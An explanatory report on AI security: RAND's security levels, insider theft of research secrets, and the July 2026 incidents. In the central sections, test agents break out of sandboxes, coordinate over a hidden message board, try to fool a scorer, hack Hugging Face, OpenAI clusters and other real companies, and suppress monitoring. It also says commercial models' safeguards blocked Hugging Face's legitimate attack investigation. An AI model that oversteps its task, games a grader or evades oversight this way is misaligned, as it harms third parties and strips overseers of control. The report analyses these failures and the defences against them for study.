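Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt RAND's five security levels to research secrets, keeping the category of attacker RAND assigns to each level. The measures for research secrets are added to those for weights. A provider may choose, for example, level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research secrets if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

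| Level | Examples of added measures | Burden on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key devices | Very small |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| 3 | Formal compartments, limits on copying text and capturing screens, software that detects unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
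| 4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material, strict travel rules, reporting of relationships, no AI coding assistants that run on outside computers | Heavy |
| 5 | Government-style clearance, no remote work, living quarters on site | Extreme |

The main idea is to divide information into compartments that only named people may see. One group might know how a provider prepares its data and another how it does reinforcement learning, so that no single employee can take the whole training method. At level 2, employees simply avoid sharing information too widely. At level 3 the login system enforces a list of names, at level 4 encryption separates the compartments, and at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

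At level 4, RAND also recommends "canary traps", which use deliberate misinformation to detect leaks. For example, a provider could give each reader a slightly different version of a document and identify the source of a leaked copy by its errors.

RAND intends level 3 to stop most insiders, and several of its measures fit the Ding case closely. Limits on copying text might have stopped him from pasting documents into Apple Notes. Software that compares employees' behaviour might have flagged that he was collecting hundreds of documents. Narrower compartments might also have helped, since it isn't obvious why an engineer who worked on GPU software needed the internal specifications of a TPU. At level 4, fingerprint or face checks at sensitive doors would stop people from using someone else's badge.

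Google already had a system to detect data leaving its network and restricted access to documents by job. A provider could have every measure on RAND's list for level 3 and still miss an insider if nobody follows up on what the systems record.

### What the measures cost

Compartments slow research because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and a team that can't read another team's results may spend weeks on a problem its colleagues have already solved. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong measures provide security but are expensive, and they disagreed about whether the security is worth the expense. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of measures such as soundproof rooms, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states.

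A provider can't put off the decision too long, because secure buildings and clearance programmes can take years to set up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest starting both early, even if it's unclear whether the provider will need them. They also think levels 4 and 5 might require help from the government.

Staff can also leave for a competitor, and California, where many leading American AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that forbid this. An engineer may take skills and general knowledge to a new job, but not confidential files. Google's employment agreement forbade staff to keep documents after they left, and to do conflicting work while still employed. It's much harder to say which of the things an engineer remembers belong to Google. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not recognise that something they know is a secret.

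An employer has a much clearer case when an employee has copied files. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The following month a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

This freedom to change employers hurts the company that loses an engineer, but it helps every provider hire. It's probably one reason so many AI companies have developed in the same place. To limit the harm from departures, a provider can pay engineers enough to stay or restrict how much each of them learns.

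### Should providers screen their staff more strictly?

Screening matters most for secrets that people can memorise. Monitoring software can detect someone uploading a thousand documents, but not someone describing an idea to a friend, so a provider can do little to protect such secrets except choose carefully whom to tell. RAND's workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and recruitment, as the most serious threat. A state may even train its own people to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. Compartments limit what such people can take, without helping the provider identify them. The threat of prison may not deter many people if a year's theft of trade secrets leads to less than a year in prison.

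Yet stricter checks on applicants would probably not have stopped Ding. Google hired him three years before he began copying files, and he seems mainly to have wanted to start a company. If Chhabria's reading of the evidence is right, screening for links to Chinese intelligence would have missed that motive.

Vetting can also turn into suspicion by nationality, as happened when the US government prosecuted university scientists over their ties to China. In the first of these cases to reach trial, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a researcher at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, finding that he had been caught in confusing rules and had made no definitive attempt to deceive the government (Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021)). In Ding's case, Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have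 brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he rejected Ding's argument that prosecutors had removed potential jurors because of their Chinese descent, finding the prosecutors' other reasons credible (MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026)).

Nationality is a poor test for practical reasons too. It casts suspicion on many honest researchers and misses people of trusted nationalities who need money or hold a grudge. Some of the honest researchers will leave, and they may take what they know to a competitor, perhaps in China, so the test could cause the leaks it is meant to prevent.

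The signs that Ding was a risk were all in his behavior: he had a second job, raised money for a competing company, uploaded confidential files and faked his presence at the office. A provider can check every employee for such behavior, whatever their nationality, and repeat the checks while they have access. Full clearance makes more sense for the few people who know the most valuable methods, especially if the provider has good reason to think that a state is trying to plant someone. For everyone else, the money would probably be better spent on staff to review logs.

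Some researchers want to apply similar checks to AI models. The policy memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) addresses models deployed by US government agencies and their contractors. It recommends testing these models in realistic situations, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they could do if testing and monitoring both fail. It calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which goes too far. A provider can test a model with thousands of invented temptations before giving it access to anything, which it can't do with an engineer. But a model with Ding's permissions could copy in minutes the 1,255 documents that took him a year.

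## July 2026: models under test break into real companies' systems

AI agents inside a provider's network already have much of the access that an outside attacker would need to steal, and the strongest models can also write exploits. Thousands of copies of a new model may run on the provider's research computers before the public knows about it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore lists "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a security risk alongside the theft of weights.

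Tests of hacking ability are especially risky. To measure what a model can do, the provider switches off the safeguards used in the public version, tells the model to attack a target and gives it plenty of time. The provider has to do this before release, when it knows least about the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test and took over some of OpenAI's research computers. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude had broken into three other organisations.

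### Cheating on impossible tasks

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents worked in sandboxed virtual computers without direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that had internet access.

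According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of these were probably impossible, because not every vulnerability can be turned into an attack. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were using the same package service, and began leaving each other messages there.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote it on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

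Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that produced the flag for any task. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of agents worked on fooling the scorer. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

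OpenAI (2026) at first said the models were after the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that this was a lesser goal. Better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them and were trying to find out how OpenAI would mark them.

### What the agents reached

The agents got in by combining flaws in Hugging Face's software with login credentials that its users had accidentally left on the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services.

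Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so tampering with its files could have spread the damage widely. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents changed one private code repository, but the change never reached released software.

An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of this activity. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributed roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

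Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it anyway. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few declined, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

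The investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removal. They also had to use AI models to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they describe these models as often unreliable. Their account of the agents' motives is the best available, but it rests largely on what the agents wrote about themselves.

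### Five warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that the board existed |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
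| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown AI agent | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

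The 27 June entry is the most damaging, because the responders had identified both the test and the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company had the evidence and didn't act on it, as happened with Ding's uploads at Google.

OpenAI already ran monitors that read models' reasoning during much of its training and most internal coding work, but it did not use them during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the safeguards that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but it could have monitored the models' reasoning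 without that problem.

### The agents on OpenAI's research computers

While Hugging Face was cleaning up, agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 13 July they regained administrator control of the package service, and on 19 July they went much further.

In one test run, agents escaped their container and took full control of the machine it ran on. They used a recently published flaw in the machine's operating system, so updating it promptly might have stopped them. In a separate run, agents based on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these to become administrators of a whole research cluster, a group of computers that ran the virtual machines for tests. From there they reached access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's cloud secrets. They also changed the network in a way that may have exposed part of the research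 infrastructure to the internet.

OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to communicate. The company began rebuilding the cluster, locked away the weights of the main research model and stopped all work with it. OpenAI said the events had not affected customer data or its products, and it has not reported that agents reached any model weights.

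That last point is reassuring, but it is probably due in part to the agents' goal, which was a better test score. An outside attacker with the same administrator access would have used it for something else. METR and Redwood could not assess how close the agents came to anything more valuable, because these events fell outside the agreed scope.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic began looking through its own records on 23 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in all.

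All six runs took place in a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although its prompts stated that it had none.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and it broke into the real one, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that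 the target was real, and stopped.

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic's July account doesn't give the number of runs that had an open connection, so this rate doesn't measure how often Claude behaves this way when it has the chance.

The search also missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January. Nobody noticed the attack until August, when Anthropic found it while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

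In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", arguing that the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. It later took back part of this in a longer assessment, where it found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

In the most informative experiments, researchers restarted the models partway through their original runs. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, may have been luck.

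In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

### Hugging Face's defence, and the models that refused to help

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. To learn what the intruder had done, the company then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually take days.

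Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Attack logs are full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The model's developer, Z.AI, is one of the six Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models.

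Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside Hugging Face. The company did not yet know who was attacking it. It suspected either a hosted model with broken safeguards or an open-weight model with no safeguards. The attack actually came from a provider's own model, whose safeguards had been deliberately switched off.

The programmer Simon Willison called the incident "the strongest case yet" that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. But Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised choosing a capable model that can run on one's own computers and testing it before an emergency.

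This seems right, at least for organisations that can afford it. A company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply to an approved-access programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in. Approval also doesn't help when a model is unavailable, as Fable 5 was under the export controls in June. And a provider whose own systems are under attack may have to shut down the service its customers rely on.

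Running a local model means paying for hardware and keeping the model up to date, and the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Hugging Face's business includes running AI models, but a hospital would probably need a security contractor to keep a local model ready for it. Attackers can already use the same open-weight models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It removed the package service from its research sandboxes and put two separate layers of network isolation around risky work. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe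 alert is false.

Anthropic built a classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. It also wrote rules requiring outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model as it works. Testers should phrase limits in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may be false.

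That spring, Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, particularly those run by other companies. Anthropic had lost control of Mythos Preview through an outside evaluator's access in April, so outside evaluators deserved more attention.

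Both companies also use their models to attack their own sandboxes and find weaknesses. When OpenAI reviewed the package service after the incident, its models found further vulnerabilities. If OpenAI had used its models defensively on its own test equipment before the incident, they might have found the vulnerabilities that the agents used.

### A containment failure or a new kind of insider?

Ordinary isolation would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic. The models used a connection that had been left open, and Anthropic itself believes nothing would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

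OpenAI's case is less simple, since its agents got through a barrier by exploiting unknown flaws. Even so, OpenAI had told many agents to hack something and given them a shared service with an internet connection. A cautious engineer could have objected to that without knowing of any particular flaw. The unknown flaws also don't excuse the response in June, when staff knew what the agents were doing and let them continue.

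Stronger isolation is harder to rely on for agents that do ordinary work. A test can run in an isolated environment, but an agent that writes a provider's code needs to read that code, and one that runs experiments needs access to the research computers. These agents therefore have the access of an insider. At OpenAI, agents didn't need to break in to use the first message board, because they could write to it with a shared credential that the company had given them for installing software.

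The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (reported in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Unlike some human insiders, the agents had no rival employer and no buyer for what they took, and neither company found evidence that its models had set out to harm anyone. A provider can also rerun an agent from the moment it went wrong and change one fact at a time, as Anthropic did. But a human employee would almost certainly fail to get 700 colleagues to join a break-in within a couple of days. Checking agents one by one may miss the danger that they will influence each other, because some of OpenAI's agents had doubts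 until they read what the others were doing.

Poor containment explains most of what happened in July. But the insider comparison will probably become more useful as providers use agents for more of their own work, because each permission that helps an agent do that work also weakens its sandbox.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on poor containment. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous.

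Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants the court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up its profits from those practices. He called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

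The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on who discovered the agents' role. The complaint says OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI, its own alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and it then contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI was late in both accounts, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that alert.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Anthropic's incidents support his point that the problem is widespread, but they do less to explain why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue after finding the message board.

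## RAND's five security levels and the standard for the highest one

In its complaint, California calls OpenAI's test environment flawed, but there is no agreed measure of how secure an AI provider should be. The five security levels in RAND's 2024 study come closest. People in the field use them as shorthand, with "SL3" standing for a long list of locks, rules and checks. The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a provider at a high level could still let strangers use an unreleased model, as Anthropic did in April.

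### How RAND built the levels

The researchers began with their five classes of attacker and then collected ways of stealing weights, which they call attack vectors. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that were not public. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories.

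| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the software that checks logins |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
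| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that a computer gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment the provider buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Some of these are cheaper than they sound. A USB cable that costs $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

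Next, experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. Each rating was an estimate of the chance that a single operation could use the vector to get closer to the weights, even if stealing them also required other vectors. The experts commented on draft ratings over several rounds and then debated them in workshops.

Finally, the researchers turned the ratings into lists of defences. They placed each defence at the lowest level whose class of attacker scored above 1 on the vector that the defence blocks. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a provider needs defences against those eight only from SL4 upwards. They also adjusted the lists for needs that no single vector captures, such as backup when one defence fails.

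### What separates the levels

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
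| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A narrow software interface to the weights, decoys for intruders, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | A hardware limit on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | A completely isolated network for weights not serving users, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

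SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 the provider has to assume that an attacker may already have access, perhaps as an employee. Staff can run or adjust a model only through a program designed to make copying its weights difficult.

At SL4 the provider enforces the most important limits in hardware instead of relying on software. The main example is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. In 2024, RAND considered the technology promising but not yet ready for everyday use.

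RAND said that no provider could reach SL5 at the time. It also defined SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at those levels can "likely" stop their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

The number of layers grows so fast because each added layer reduces an attacker's chance of getting through them all. If a state has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers are independent, it gets through two of them 9% of the time, four about 0.8% of the time, and eight about once in 15,000 attempts. But the layers are far less independent if one administrator can switch off several at once, and bribing that person may be easier than defeating any of the layers.

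A provider also can't reach a security level by making up for weak defences in one area with strong ones in another. Armed guards at the data centre won't help if an engineer has left a copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

### How much of this is judgement

The ratings reflect what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, and are not measurements or true averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The researchers set aside an expert's view if known cases contradicted it.

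The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. On the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impossible. Nearly everyone supported confidential computing and well-built basic infrastructure.

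Nobody has systematically tested the levels against real attackers, so there is no figure for how often an SL3 provider fends off a criminal syndicate. Public records couldn't provide a similar figure for state attackers, because most of their top-priority attacks never become public, according to many of RAND's national security experts. RAND says its lists are a starting point for security teams and not a complete standard.

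The lists have also aged. RAND defined the attackers by their people, time and money, and rated what they could do in 2024. AI models have since become able to build exploits. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post written after the Mythos breach in April 2026, reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, also expects AI to strengthen attackers with modest resources. A ten-person gang with a good model may now be able to do what only a state could do in 2024. If so, the measures on the old SL3 list are no longer enough to stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. Routes such as bribery have probably changed less.

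### The SL5 standard

RAND described SL5 in outline and left much of the engineering open. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, has written a more detailed draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026). The group's technical track includes about 100 specialists from AI providers, government and data-centre companies. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

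The task force wants providers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it isn't asking them to work at that level today. The draft, still at version 0.1, therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, new chips, reliable suppliers and staff vetting.

The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them in and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control calls for access vestibules, small spaces between two interlocking doors, at locations the organisation chooses. The SL5 draft requires them at every entrance and exit of the protected zones and adds sensors to detect anyone slipping in behind a colleague. A provider that already follows the catalogue can see what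 would be new. The draft leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 would also need, and later versions are supposed to draw these from existing government baselines.

The basic design is a private network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", even more isolated areas that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Some of the requirements are severe:

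- Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, an idea that researchers have also tested in experiments. Anything larger has to leave on encrypted physical media.
- Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. All code has to pass tests and receive a digital signature first.
- Two authorised people must be present in a protected zone at all times. Anyone without the highest of five in-house clearances needs an escort, including repair technicians.
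- Protected zones have no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows.
- Equipment running the most sensitive models sits in racks that reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One reason is that an advanced model might vary its emissions to send messages.

The draft calls for AI chips that protect their own memory even when an attacker fully controls the computer they are plugged into, which may be the hardest part to achieve. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depend on that computer's processor for this protection, and the company's threat model excludes physical attacks. A provider can't add the missing features to a finished chip, so it has to persuade the chipmaker to include them while the chip is being designed.

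The network has no outside connection, so it couldn't run a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a provider whose models do most of its AI research. Such a provider might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and could sell access to a weaker one instead.

Even internal work would become harder. Training one model across several sites normally means exchanging large amounts of data between them. If couriers had to carry that data between enclaves, such training might be impossible, or the sites might synchronise only once a day. The draft leaves this question open and invites evidence that could justify relaxing the rule.

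The draft also identifies problems the task force doesn't know how to solve. A private company can't investigate job applicants as thoroughly as a government can, so the highest level may need government help. Everything a model reads from outside must be screened for hidden attacks, such as training data designed to corrupt it, but the draft says the best available detectors don't stop sophisticated attackers.

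Certification looks like another weak point. The provider's own security chief or site manager would approve the protected buildings, and would presumably be under pressure to open an expensive data centre on time. The draft itself raises the question of whether private certification means much compared with government approval. A company could also adopt a cheaper substitute for the hardest rules and still call the result SL5.

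The draft treats misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, as a kind of insider, but it has no measures aimed specifically at them. Much of it would still help. For example, it would not allow an internal service with internet access, like the one OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face in July. According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier providers, which may soon make some of the design easier to judge.

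### Where providers stand

The public evidence on the providers' actual security consists mostly of outsiders' estimates. In *Security*, a talk on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said she thought most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few advanced ones might have begun on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. She said that this was her own assessment and that the companies hadn't published the information. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also put most of them at SL2 or SL3, and suggested that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

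Thiergart worked with the companies' security teams, so she was better placed than most outsiders to judge. But she also said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2, so a company that allowed it had not fully met SL2.

By 2026 the estimates were a little higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 but doesn't explain why. The post does give some concrete evidence about Anthropic, whose February 2026 risk report described allowing only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limited outgoing data, but it did so through network controls, while SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit.

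The same post describes Anthropic's lapses that spring as signs of "a low baseline security posture". This doesn't quite contradict the SL3 estimate, because the lapses involved documents, source code and access to a model, and nobody reached any weights. But SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the provider, and Anthropic's vendor environment in April doesn't seem to have met that requirement.

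The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that security varies across the industry, but avoids naming a level. According to the report, some developers have committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments. It also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* has since adopted a standard for misuse risks called "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Like the other commitments, this describes what a company intends to do, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has done it.

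The best-defended providers are probably near SL3, with some parts of SL4, and nobody seems to think that any provider has reached SL5. Independent audits would be much better evidence than these guesses. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked methods for auditing AI companies as the seventh most important priority in AI security.

### The record of thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. The intruders of 2026 used an unreleased model, collected answers for distillation, or got into servers and internal messages, but no one has disclosed that they took weights.

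RAND knew of one clear case in which a leading model's weights had leaked, and perhaps a second. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed almost as well as GPT-4. Both leaks seem to have come from people who had received a copy legitimately, so stronger defences against outside hackers would not have prevented them.

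The absence of known thefts since then is fairly good evidence about criminals, who usually have to reveal a theft to profit from it, by selling the file or demanding a ransom. It is much weaker evidence about states. An intelligence agency could secretly run a stolen model on its own computers for years. It might also have decided that theft wasn't worth the trouble while it could distil the model or download one nearly as good.

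### How much is it worth to protect the weights?

People who want much stronger security worry first about what a thief could do with a stolen model, whose safeguards are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight Meta model, for under $200 of computing. A thief could presumably do something similar with a model like Mythos 5.

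They also worry about losing a national lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a leak of research secrets could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. The same applies to weights. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Nevo goes further and proposes a national sprint to reach SL5.

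**The open-weight objection.** If anyone can download a model almost as good, stolen weights soon lose most of their value. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. In October 2026 CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported researchers' view that China's open-weight models were helping it close the gap with the US. Suppose a new model starts nine months ahead of the best open one, and a spy needs three months to steal it. The spy's employer then gets six months of advantage before an equivalent model is free. (The figures are invented, but the real ones may not be very different.)

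Six months can still matter a great deal. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it thought a head start of about that length would let defenders fix serious flaws, and a theft would give attackers the same head start. An intruder who stays hidden can also steal later models, so the harm can continue after the first stolen file is no longer useful. And a provider's most dangerous internal models may never have an open equivalent, especially those it has trained to misbehave for research.

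Thiergart argues that sabotage would still be a danger even if China had caught up completely. When two countries are level and their models do much of the research, each has a strong incentive to damage the other's work, for example by corrupting training data. This argument is probably the best reply to the open-weight objection, because a freely available model doesn't protect a provider against sabotage. But it supports guarding the integrity of training systems more than keeping weights secret. It also depends on a forecast that automated research will move so fast that a delay of weeks or months could be decisive.

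Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, defended open weights after the July break-in, arguing that companies under attack need models they can run and adapt themselves. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended preparing to act if capabilities grew. These are good reasons to let companies publish their models, but they don't justify leaving unpublished ones poorly protected. A company can test a model before publishing it and hold it back if it proves too dangerous, but a thief can take models that are untested or have been held back.

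Even advocates of SL5 accept that it could badly slow a provider's research. In her talk, Thiergart said that government-style compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much to be practical, that US security clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would agree to live next to a data centre in the desert. The RAND experts argued most about such measures. If only careful companies adopt them, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the most capable model could end up at the company with the weakest security.

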